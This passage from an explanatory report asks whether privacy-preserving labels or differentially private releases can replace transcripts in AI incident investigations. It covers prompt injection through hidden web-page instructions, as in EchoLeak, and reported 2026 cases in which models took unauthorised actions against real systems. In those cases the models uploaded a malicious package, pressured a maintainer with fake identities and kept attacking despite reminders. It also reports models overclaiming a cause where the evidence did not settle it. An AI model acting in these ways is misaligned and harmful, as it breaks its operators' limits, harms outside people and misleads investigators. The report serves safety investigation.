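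4. Split each remaining group by the next label, and repeat the noise and the cut-off until the sequences reach length h.
5. Correct impossible counts, such as a branch larger than the one it grew from, and write out as many copies of each sequence as its final count.

Each session belongs to only one group at each position, so the groups don't have to share the budget for that position.

With 200 sessions from 200 users, h = 3 and ε = 1, each position gets a third of the privacy budget, so the noise has a standard deviation of 4.2 and the cut-off is 8.5. The table shows one possible release.

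| Sequence | True count | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| `USER_REQUEST`, `READ_EXTERNAL`, `REPORT_DONE` | 120 | 119 |
| `USER_REQUEST`, `RUN_CODE`, `TOOL_ERROR` | 60 | 57 |
| `USER_REQUEST`, `READ_PRIVATE`, `SEND_EXTERNAL` | 17 | 16 |
| `USER_REQUEST`, `RUN_CODE`, `REFUSE` | 0 | 9 |
| `USER_REQUEST`, `REFUSE`, `SEND_EXTERNAL` | 3 | Missing |

The first sequence had a noisy count of 117 after two labels and 121 after three. A true count can't rise as labels are added, so the method replaced both noisy counts with their average. The method dropped the last sequence at its second label, where the true count was 3 sessions and the noisy count was 5.

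The recipient sees nine refusals that never happened and misses the three sessions in which the assistant refused and then sent data anyway. Errors like these are not unusual. An empty group passes the cut-off about 3% of the time, and the third position has 33 empty groups, so about one of them will pass on average. The three real failures would pass both cut-offs about 0.6% of the time.

The method does much better with common patterns in large datasets. Chen, Fung and Desai tested it on 1.2 million transit records with ε = 1 and a maximum length of 12. The protected data gave the 50 most common patterns correctly. Its top 250 included 197 of the true top 250 and 53 patterns that did not belong there.

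They also report average errors below 10% when counting how many passengers had visited a given set of stations. However, their measure divides each error by the true count or by 0.1% of the dataset (about 1,210 passengers), whichever is larger. If three people had made an unusual journey and the release showed none, the measured error would be only 0.25%. This measure is reasonable for planning bus routes, but a method could miss every rare failure in an incident file and still score well on it.

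Length is another problem. An earlier observation was that records with ten or more items usually can't be both private and useful, and Chen, Fung and Desai extend it to journeys. A maximum length of 12 would cut off about half of the median coding session, possibly including the failure.

### Counting short runs of labels

The groups in a prefix tree shrink with every step, so noise eventually overwhelms their counts. *Differentially Private Sequential Data Publication via Variable-Length N-Grams* (Chen, Acs and Castelluccia, 2012) instead counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive items anywhere in a sequence. For instance, `READ_PRIVATE`, `SEND_EXTERNAL` is a 2-gram in Marta's session. Short runs can have large counts even if almost every complete session is unique.

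Exact counts of short runs might seem harmless, but the paper proves that anyone with exact counts for runs of every length could rebuild the whole dataset. The method therefore adds noise and stops at runs of about five items. It starts with single labels and extends a run only if its noisy count reaches

θ = ℓ · ln(|I|/2) / ε′,

where ℓ is the maximum session length, |I| is the number of labels, and ε′ is the budget for that count. One session can contain up to ℓ runs of a given length, so the noise also grows with ℓ. The cut-off is high enough that each invented run leads to at most one more invented run on average. With 12 labels, 20-step sessions and a fifth of a total ε of 1, the cut-off is about 179. The method spends more of the budget on runs that it expects to end early, which lowers the cut-off for them.

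To build longer sequences, the method joins runs that overlap. If c is a noisy count, it estimates

c(abcd) ≈ c(abc) · c(bcd) / c(bc).

This assumes that the next step depends only on the last few, which can be badly wrong for incidents. Suppose 100 sessions contain `READ_EXTERNAL` immediately followed by `READ_PRIVATE`, another 100 contain `READ_PRIVATE` immediately followed by `SEND_EXTERNAL`, and none contains all three in a row. Two-step counts alone give an estimate of 100 × 100 / 200 = 50 for the three-step run. Even before any noise is added, the release would show 50 sessions that resemble Marta's data leak when there were none. The real method would count this three-step run directly, but it would still have to infer whether a hidden instruction and a data transfer ten steps later belonged to the same session.

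In tests, short runs preserved common patterns better than prefix trees. One dataset covered nearly a million visits to the MSNBC news website, with pages sorted into 17 categories, which is close to the twelve labels here. With ε = 1, Chen, Acs and Castelluccia correctly identified 97 of the 100 most common patterns using short runs, compared with 89 using the prefix tree. In the Montreal data, they identified 98 using short runs and 85 using the prefix tree. Short runs also reduced count errors by 32% to 63% across the settings they tested. They also point out that the Laplace mechanism can't give reliable answers when the true count is very small.

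Kim and colleagues extended this approach to user-level protection. A user with m different runs adds only 1/√m to the total for each, so heavy users have no more overall influence than light ones. This avoids adding more noise, but it also weakens the signal. If everyone who shares a failure has 100 different runs, it takes ten times as many users to reach the same total as it would if each had only one run.

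The method adds noise from a normal distribution and checks a longer run only if both shorter runs inside it have passed the cut-off. It sets the cut-offs so that invented runs should make up at most a chosen share of the output (1% in the tests). On Reddit posts with ε = 4, it recovered 90% of the runs of six to eight words that appeared at least 100 times. On the MSNBC visits with ε = 1, it released 7,739 runs, compared with 4,116 for an earlier method that did not use the fact that longer runs contain shorter ones.

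For runs of two or more labels, the cut-off doesn't affect privacy, because the method adds noise to every eligible run, including runs nobody produced. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) uses this to set different cut-offs for different runs without using more of the privacy budget. For example, a provider could lower the cut-off for `REFUSE`, `SEND_EXTERNAL` because a refusal followed by a transfer is worth investigating. The release would contain more real examples of such patterns but also more invented ones, and the recipient couldn't tell which were real.

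### Versions for event logs

Researchers have adapted these ideas to event logs like the hospital records discussed earlier. In 2019, Mannhardt and colleagues used a prefix tree to release noisy counts of complete activity sequences, along with counts of how often one activity directly follows another. PRIPEL, a method from 2020, starts with noisy sequences and attaches noisy versions of the times and other details from similar real cases.

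Noise in a prefix tree can create nonsensical cases, such as a patient who leaves hospital before arriving. SaCoFa, a method from 2021, favours sequences that fit the normal rules of the process. This helps a hospital study ordinary care, but incident investigators may be looking for sequences that break the rules. For example, a refused action followed by the same action looks like a data error, so a plausibility rule might remove it.

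### Differential privacy for AI conversations

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private alternative to Clio. A language model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A differentially private algorithm uses these numbers to find cluster centres. Urania adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips small clusters.

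For each sampled conversation in a remaining cluster, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. A second call to the model writes a summary from those keywords alone, so instructions planted in a conversation can't make it copy someone's secret into the summary.

The team tested Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics from a version without differential privacy also appeared in the private summaries. The total ε below includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for creating the keyword list.

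| Privacy setting | ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the setting called "high" offers a weak mathematical guarantee. With ε = 5, an attacker's chance of being right could rise from 50% to 99.3%. This is a worst-case limit, and real attacks may learn far less. A simple test with ε = 21 measured how well an attacker could tell whether a dataset contained one sensitive conversation. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the version without differential privacy, where guessing would score 0.5. The attack was too weak to reveal much about either system. Urania's resistance to Annamalai and colleagues' attack is stronger evidence, although Kairouz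 worked on both papers.

Much of the loss comes from the clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest privacy setting and 300 at the strongest. Summaries also became vaguer. For example, a conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian was filed under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge preferred the private summaries 62% to 70% of the time, but in a separate test both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the loss of detail more. Their privacy guarantee also applies to one conversation at a time, so a person with many conversations gets weaker protection.

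*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) avoids private clustering by drawing up its list of concepts in advance from separate data. Software assigns each record to a few concepts with a total weight of at most 1. For user-level protection, it adds up each user's weights and scales them down if the sum exceeds a limit. It then adds noise to each concept's total and releases the concepts with the largest noisy totals, typically the top ten. A language model uses this list, called a semantic plan, to write a summary, and a checker rejects claims that the list doesn't support.

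Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints, beauty product reviews and restaurant reviews, not on AI conversations. With user-level protection and a limit of 1 per user, the versions that added noise to every concept preserved nearly all the weight of the true top ten and performed well even with small privacy budgets. A version that used part of its budget to choose the concepts did worse at those budgets.

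For complaints at ε = 1, an AI judge gave the semantic plan's summaries an average of 4.67 out of 5 for coverage and 3.67 for insight, while summaries based on noisy counts of the complaint categories averaged 5 and 4. Each average came from only three summaries, and the judge compared each summary with the released data rather than the original records. Still, the result gives little reason to use a complicated system if a short list of labels already describes the data well.

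Razeghi also planted records that matched a concept already on the list. The concept rarely entered the plan when few records supported it, and entered more often when more did. Even without noise, a top-ten list would omit a serious failure if ten ordinary failures each affected more people.

### Why a failure in three users disappears

A provider that looks for new patterns, rather than counting a fixed list, faces an extra difficulty. Publishing an unusual label sequence reveals that at least one user produced it, even if the count beside it is noisy. The provider must therefore withhold patterns that only a few users share. For a standard method that adds noise to each pattern's count, Liu and colleagues give the cut-off

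τ = ⌈(1/ε′) · ln((e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1)δ′))⌉,

where ε′ = ε/m, δ′ = δ/m, m is the number of patterns that one user may contribute, and the outer brackets mean rounding up. With one pattern per user, ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, the cut-off is 14. The provider publishes a pattern only if its noisy count exceeds this.

| Users with the failure | Chance that the pattern appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2.6 million |
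| 3 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

If each user may contribute ten patterns, the cut-off rises to 132. The cut-off does not depend on the total number of users, so a larger provider can detect failures that affect a smaller share of its users. Among 10 million users, for example, 20 people are one in 500,000.

A higher ε would help investigators but weaken privacy. With ε = 5 and one pattern per user, the cut-off falls to 3, and a failure affecting four users would appear in the release 99% of the time. But an attacker's confidence in a guess about a user could then rise from 50% to 99.3%, compared with 73% at ε = 1, ignoring the small effect of δ.

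Waiting for more cases helps only with failures that keep happening. If a failure affected three new users each week, it would take five weeks to reach 15 users, and the provider would have a month of avoidable incidents. Checking the growing file every week would also use the earliest users' privacy budget five times.

A fixed watch list works somewhat better, but only for failures known in advance. The provider can publish a noisy count for every item, including those with no cases, so an item's appearance no longer reveals anything. Suppose the list has 100 kinds of failure, each user counts towards at most one, and ε = 1. Noise would give about four kinds that never happened a count of three or more, so three real cases wouldn't stand out. A count of ten probably would, because noise alone reaches ten only about once in 30,000 counts.

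Differential privacy works well for published statistics on frequent events. If the number of users with data disclosure alerts rose from 212 in March to 260 in April, the added noise would barely affect the comparison. A provider could also publish the most common label sequences leading to a tool error, or compare how often two widely used models ignore corrections.

An investigator who wants to know why Marta's assistant attached the absence list needs evidence that depends strongly on what happened in her session. User-level differential privacy with a small ε prevents any release from depending that strongly on one person's data, and larger datasets or better algorithms can't remove that limit.

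## Which questions about an incident can labels answer?

A label sequence can show what an AI system did and in what order, but even without added noise, it rarely shows why. To find the cause, investigators usually need the text the system read and any reasoning that led to the action.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators follow a chain of causes back from an accident instead of stopping at the last mistake. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

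- System causes come from how developers built the agent. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual causes come from the particular task, tools and information. Examples are a vague request, a tool with more access than the task needs, and a web page with hidden instructions.
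- Cognitive errors are failures in handling the task. The agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses a bad course of action, or carries out a good one badly. The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't assume that AI systems think like people.

One incident can have causes of all three kinds. In Marta's session, the venue's page contained a hidden instruction (contextual), the software failed to filter it out (system), and the assistant treated it as a legitimate request (cognitive).

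Each kind of cause needs different evidence. User prompts and outside material such as web pages help test contextual causes. System prompts, scaffolding logs and records of changes to the model help test system causes. The model's reasoning, responses and actions help test all three kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues also list timestamps and identifiers as useful for all three, so an abstracted record keeps some of the evidence. But a label keeps only the type of an action, and many of these tests depend on what the action contained.

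In the EchoLeak case, Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

The table applies this approach to four of the records a provider might keep.

| Investigator's question | Full transcript | Free-text summary | Label sequence with times | Alert counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
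| What kinds of action happened, and in what order? | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Did the assistant ask before it sent data? | Yes | If the writer mentioned it | Yes, if the labels are right | No |
| What did it send, and to whom? | Yes | If the writer mentioned it | No | No |
| Did the user, a web page or the model prompt the action? | Usually | If the writer mentioned it | No | No |
| What did the assistant overlook or misunderstand? | Partly | Rarely | No | No |
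| Did the system's design contribute? | Partly, with system documents | Rarely | A hint, from comparing versions | A hint, from comparing versions |
| Which other sessions had the same cause? | Yes, by searching the text | Partly | Only which had the same steps | No |
| Would it have happened if one thing had been different? | Sometimes, by replaying the session | No | No | No |

Labels can be better than transcripts for spotting trends, because a provider may be able to keep them longer. Suppose the share of sessions in which an assistant sends data without asking rises from 2% to 5% after a model update. Two years of labels would show the change, while 30 days of transcripts might not reach back to the old version. The provider would still need some text to check whether the model's behavior had changed or users had started giving it different work.

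### Three causes with the same labels

Marta's session produced the labels `USER_REQUEST`, `READ_EXTERNAL`, `READ_PRIVATE`, `SEND_EXTERNAL` and `REPORT_DONE`. At least three different stories fit them.

| What prompted the disclosure | What the transcript would contain | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The venue's page | A hidden line telling AI assistants to attach the absence list | Warn the venue and check other sessions that read the page |
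| Marta | A request to attach the list so that the venue can plan the catering | Remind staff which files they may share |
| The model | No such request from anyone, and reasoning that the list would help the venue | Restrict or retrain the assistant |

An attack, a careless employee and a faulty product could also produce the same times, so a provider with only the labels wouldn't know which it was dealing with.

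Keeping part of the text can also mislead an investigator. In the original example, one who read the assistant's reasoning about the catering but not the hidden line would probably blame the model.

Gruber and Hilgert show how an investigator can trace an OpenClaw agent's action to a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning. They also allow for actions whose origin can't be determined even with the transcript.

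A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes the general point. Let C be the cause of an incident, T the transcript, and Y the labels that a person or program makes from T. Then

I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; T),

where I(C; Y) is the average amount of information, in bits, that the labels give about the cause, and I(C; T) is the same for the transcript. Processing the transcript can preserve information about the cause or lose it, but can't add any. A skilled labeler may bring in general knowledge about attacks, but anyone reading the transcript could use the same knowledge.

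If the three stories are equally likely, an investigator needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information to identify the right one. The labels provide none of it if they are equally common under each story, and a little if they are not. Suppose this sequence of labels appears in 20% of sessions with a hidden instruction and 1% of sessions without one. Seeing it makes the odds of a hidden instruction 20 times higher. If only one session in 100,000 contains such an instruction, the odds are still only about one in 5,000. The labels would help the provider choose which sessions to examine, but wouldn't explain what happened in them.

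### Experiments with and without the text

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured how much the loss of text matters. In its simulated workflows, an agent had to update a particular record, such as a ticket or an order. In the faulty runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record. Later steps followed the reference correctly, the agent updated the wrong record, and a final check reported the mismatch.

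The test set had 96 clean runs and 216 faulty ones. The faulty runs came in pairs that had the same ending but different origins. Five AI models read versions of each run at different levels of detail and had to say whether something had gone wrong and, if so, which step had started it.

| What the models could read | Detecting a fault (F1) | Finding the step that started it |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
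| Event types, tool names and tool arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| The full record with its content blanked out | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Event types, order, status and links between events | 82.7–100% | 0% |

The last row is the closest to a label sequence. Its detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that classified every run as faulty would score 81.8%. Detection was also easier than it would be in many real incidents, because the final check had already marked the run as a failure. Marta's session, by contrast, ends with `REPORT_DONE`, and nothing in her labels shows that anything went wrong.

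The near-zero scores for finding the origin partly reflect the design of the test. Without the text of the agent's decisions, the two runs in each pair look identical, so no investigator could tell them apart. The experiment shows that such cases can exist, but not how common they are. But a test on 218 failed runs of real agent systems gave a similar result. The five models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs when they had the text, and in none when the content was blanked out.

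Zhu and Pu also tested whether the models would follow instructions to report insufficient evidence when detailed records fitted two origins equally well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out other explanations first reduced the last three figures to 38.9%, 13.9% and 0%, but made no difference to the first two models. When the records were much sparser, no model named a single origin. A provider that uses AI to investigate abstracted records should therefore be most careful with those that look detailed but lack the evidence needed to distinguish between possible origins.

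The real runs came from TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that Chen, Wang and colleagues collected from three agent systems (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026). Human experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the step at which it became unavoidable. An AI investigator then tried to find both.

| What the AI investigator could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
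| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except what each component had read | 56% | 19% |
| Only what each component wrote and its tool logs | 54% | 17% |

Even the last row contains far more than a label sequence. The agent's output was often not enough without its input, as in Marta's case. But the first row shows that a full transcript doesn't guarantee an answer. Before the experts discussed the difficult cases, they agreed only moderately on which step was decisive.

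*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method may score well by guessing where failures usually happen, because the position of the marked step can be a clue. It therefore recommends comparing results with a guess based on position alone. Some of the 17% in the last row may come from such guessing.

A shorter record can still support a good investigation if it keeps the right text. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records each step in three columns, for the agent's thought, its action and the result, and shortens only the long passages. Experts who didn't know which system had written each report rated TraceSIR's reports 9.7 points higher out of 100, on average, than Claude Code's. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, because a shorter record can be easier to use even though it contains no more information.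 Yang and colleagues didn't test bare labels, and they criticise methods that keep only summaries or selected states for losing the context needed to find a root cause.

### Wrong labels

A provider could try to record the cause of an incident by adding a label such as `FOLLOWED_PAGE_INSTRUCTION` before deleting the transcript. This would help only if such labels were usually right.

AI models are poor at naming causes, even when given the whole session. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 simulated agent sessions, about half of them unsafe. For each unsafe session, the models had to choose one of eight sources of risk, grouped under user input, the agent's surroundings, outside entities and the agent's own failures. They also had to choose one of 14 ways the agent had misbehaved.

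| Model | Safe or unsafe (F1) | Right source of risk | Right kind of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 33.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.0% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| AgentDoG, a small specialised model | 71.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% |

If a provider had used the best of these models to label causes and then deleted the text, more than half of its labels would have been wrong, with no way to correct them. Newer models may do better. The task is also hard for the people who make such tests. When Li and colleagues had human reviewers check the whole dataset, they corrected detailed labels in 129 of the 497 unsafe sessions.

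Simpler labels are more accurate, but measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score the answers. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives multi-policy accuracies of 46.3% and 43.6% for two models that classify text under written rules, and 52.2% for the company's internal model. Each model had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if every answer was right. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 93% of the time on each policy would score 48%. On two simpler public tests, the same three models had F1 scores of about 79% to 83%.

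One wrong label in a sequence can change what appears to have happened in an incident. If each label is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step sequence has a 60% chance of being entirely correct, and a 25-step sequence has a 28% chance.

More recent classifiers do better at deciding whether a message is harmful. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores messages in 14 categories of harm. Its F1 for detecting any harm is 88.8% on users' requests and 89.0% on the assistant's responses, but these figures don't measure whether it chose the right category. The training labels came from a panel of AI models, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Ovalle and colleagues leave agent transcripts with tool calls to future work.

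When limited to wrongly flagging at most 5% of safe messages, the model catches 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. Most of its alerts could still be false. If 100 of 100,000 responses were harmful, the model would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real. A reviewer with the text could tell the real alerts from the false ones, but a provider that kept only the alerts would have a misleading count.

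Labels taken from tool names avoid most of these errors, but some of the most important distinctions depend on content. For example, in an attack like EchoLeak, the hidden commands arrive in an email from an outsider, but the assistant finds them in the user's own mailbox. A program that labels every mailbox search `READ_PRIVATE` would not record that outside material had entered the session.

Approval is another example. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which sets out rules for labeling the steps of tool-using agents, uses one label, `USER_APPROVAL`, when an agent asks a customer for input before making a change. The customer's reply might supply a missing detail, choose an option or authorise the change, and the record often doesn't show which, so the label can't prove that the customer gave permission. Analysts who use this system can go back to the original messages, but a provider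 that has deleted them can't use the label to settle a dispute about what Marta approved.

### Questions that come up later

A fixed list of labels reflects the failures its designers expected. Suppose investigators learn in June that a certain kind of invisible text makes assistants disclose files, and they want to find every case since January. They could search transcripts for the text, but labels would only let them find sessions in which an assistant read outside material and later sent data, which would include many ordinary bookings and enquiries.

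The provider could add a new label in June, but couldn't apply it to sessions whose text it had already deleted. Its records would then show no cases before June and some afterwards, which could look like a sudden outbreak. If it still had the text, it could relabel the old sessions fairly easily. For example, *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a classifier that accepts a new definition in ordinary language and answers a yes-or-no question about each item. The classifier reached an F1 of 91.3% on a test with fine-grained categories.

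A category can also be too broad from the start. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same type of autonomous vehicle, one with unexpected braking and the other with a misread stop sign. A broad classification could record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause.

Some questions require an experiment. To find out whether the hidden line caused Marta's disclosure, an investigator could delete the line from the page, keep everything else the same and run the session again. One run wouldn't be enough because an agent may behave differently when given identical inputs, as Gruber and Hilgert explain. If the assistant attached the list in 12 of 20 runs with the line and none of 20 without it, the line would almost certainly be responsible.

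Such a replay needs everything the model read, the same model version and settings, the scaffolding, and the state of the tools at the time. Even a transcript may not include all of this, and a label sequence contains nothing that an investigator could feed back into the model. Researchers could write a page with a hidden instruction and show that the assistant is vulnerable to it, but that wouldn't prove this is what happened to Marta.

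Replay brought only small gains when Chen and colleagues tested it on the TraceElephant failures. Letting their AI investigator rerun parts of the failures with changes raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% at finding the right step, and from 65.9% to 66.7% at finding the right component.

### Using tags for a first look

At first, investigators may only need to decide which cases deserve closer attention, not what caused them. A detailed set of labels could be enough for that decision.

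Hur, Shin and Min (2026) built Staft, a system they presented at DFRWS APAC, a digital forensics conference. Staft replaces the content of an agent's session with short tags for the action, its target and its apparent intent, so people with limited access can sort cases without reading users' private material. When Staft creates the tags, it also links them to the sealed original through a hash, a short code calculated from the file that would change if the file were altered. An investigator who later opens the original can use the hash to check that it is the same file, but not that the tags are accurate.

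The researchers used 150 sessions from OS-HARM, a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers. The sessions covered hidden instructions, deliberate misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model. They compared Staft with Presidio, a tool that masks personal identifiers. Presidio removed the identifiers it was set to find but left nearly all the other text unchanged. On the 50 sessions with hidden instructions, Staft cut the text by 98.5%.

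The privacy test used 18 canaries (planted secrets) from 12 of the sessions. An attacker who had the tags and the user's original instruction recovered none of them, while masking left 10 recoverable. The difference is large, but the sample is small. If the true recovery rate were 15%, an attacker would still fail on all 18 about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high. The uncertainty is probably greater, because some of the canaries came from the same session.

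Hur and colleagues tested forensic value by using the tags to narrow six candidate sources to a shortlist of three. The shortlist included the true source in 94% of sessions, compared with 50% for a random shortlist, so the tags preserved some useful evidence. But an investigator who then picked one of the three at random would be right only 31% of the time, compared with 17% for a random pick from all six. Hur and colleagues accept this limit and intend the tags to guide requests for the original, not replace it.

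The canary test also measures only whether an attacker can recover secret text, not whether the pattern of tags could identify a particular person. Tags for action, target and intent carry more detail than the twelve labels used for Marta's session, so a long sequence of them could be easier to match to a user's own log, even if it reveals none of the user's words.

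## How far have real AI investigations depended on transcripts?

In several well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, investigators used transcripts mainly to explain what had gone wrong and find out how far it had spread. The first sign of trouble sometimes came from other sources, such as users' complaints or network traffic.

### Three bugs in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Users noticed in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September, explains why the bugs were hard to find.

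Privacy was one reason Anthropic's engineers had trouble identifying or reproducing the bugs. The company limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't sent in as feedback, so they couldn't examine the faulty interactions they needed.

Privacy was one cause of the delay, but Anthropic considers its reliance on noisy evaluations a more fundamental problem. Those evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The early complaints also looked like normal variation in feedback. The bugs overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them to a routine change that day in how requests were shared among servers. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of the delay each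 problem caused.

Access to conversations would have helped with some of the bugs more than others. The routing bug sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Investigators could have found this bug without reading any conversations, using a log of each request's length and the type of server that handled it.

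Another bug put stray characters into answers, such as Thai script in a reply to an English question. Anyone reading an affected answer could have seen the problem, and software could then have searched for similar cases. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. None of the twelve labels used for Marta's session would have recorded this failure.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a model's code into instructions for the chips. The bug could exclude the most probable next token from the model's choices. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A complete transcript might not have been enough to reproduce the bug.

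Users could give engineers access to a bad answer by reporting it, and Anthropic says these examples helped isolate the bugs. This works best for failures users can see. Marta would have had no reason to report her session, because the assistant told her the enquiry had been sent and didn't mention the absence list.

### How investigators found the 2026 incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered an incident through network traffic. In July 2026, it was running AI agents through hacking exercises on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately enabled. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious code change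 to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Nobody needed to read a transcript to raise that alarm, so records without conversation text can be enough for detection. But the alarm came late. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

The alert concerned one test system, and AISI used transcripts to find out what else had happened. It reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour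 it might have missed.

Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, including these three, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

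The scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review because they showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

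A log of network connections might have exposed all four cases much earlier. The tests weren't supposed to connect to the internet, so even one connection would have been suspicious. Such a log would have been less informative at AISI, where agents were allowed online to download tools. It would also be less informative for an office assistant like Marta's, which contacts outside websites all day as part of its job.

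### Why the agents kept going

Anthropic changed its explanation after studying the transcripts more closely. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. The models had often written this in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards this belief, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

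The case that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Researchers showed each result returned by the model's tools to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original session, the model clearly recognised such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

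The researchers then replayed parts of the session with facts changed.

| Change to the session | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan | Acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Added a line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
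| Added a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| Added no reminder | Never stopped |

These results undermine the July explanation. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, evidence that the internet was real should have made the model more cautious, but only an unambiguous statement did. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because of what it had already been doing. A label sequence with `USER_CORRECTION` followed by more actions might hint at this pattern, but it wouldn't show whether those actions broke the user's instruction.

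AISI ran similar experiments on its own incident, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the summary an agent writes of its earlier work when a session becomes too long to keep in full. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the agent continue with simulated tools, so nothing it did could affect anyone.

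With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Even when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

Five other models showed a similar gap between words and actions, although the result depended on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

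Replay helped much more here than in the TraceElephant experiment described earlier, where it barely improved an AI investigator's accuracy. The investigator in that experiment had to identify which step had caused a failure. AISI and Anthropic already knew which actions were harmful, and used replay to find out why the model had taken them.

### What labels would have shown

The table compares some of the findings from 2026 with what a label sequence could have shown, using the twelve labels from Marta's session.

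| Finding | Evidence that revealed it | What the labels would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in supposedly offline tests had reached the internet | Signs of internet access in the transcripts | Contact with outside systems, but not whether they were real or simulated |
| An agent used fake identities to press a real person to accept its code | The agent's messages and reasoning, and activity on a public website | Several `SEND_EXTERNAL` labels, without the recipient or the purpose |
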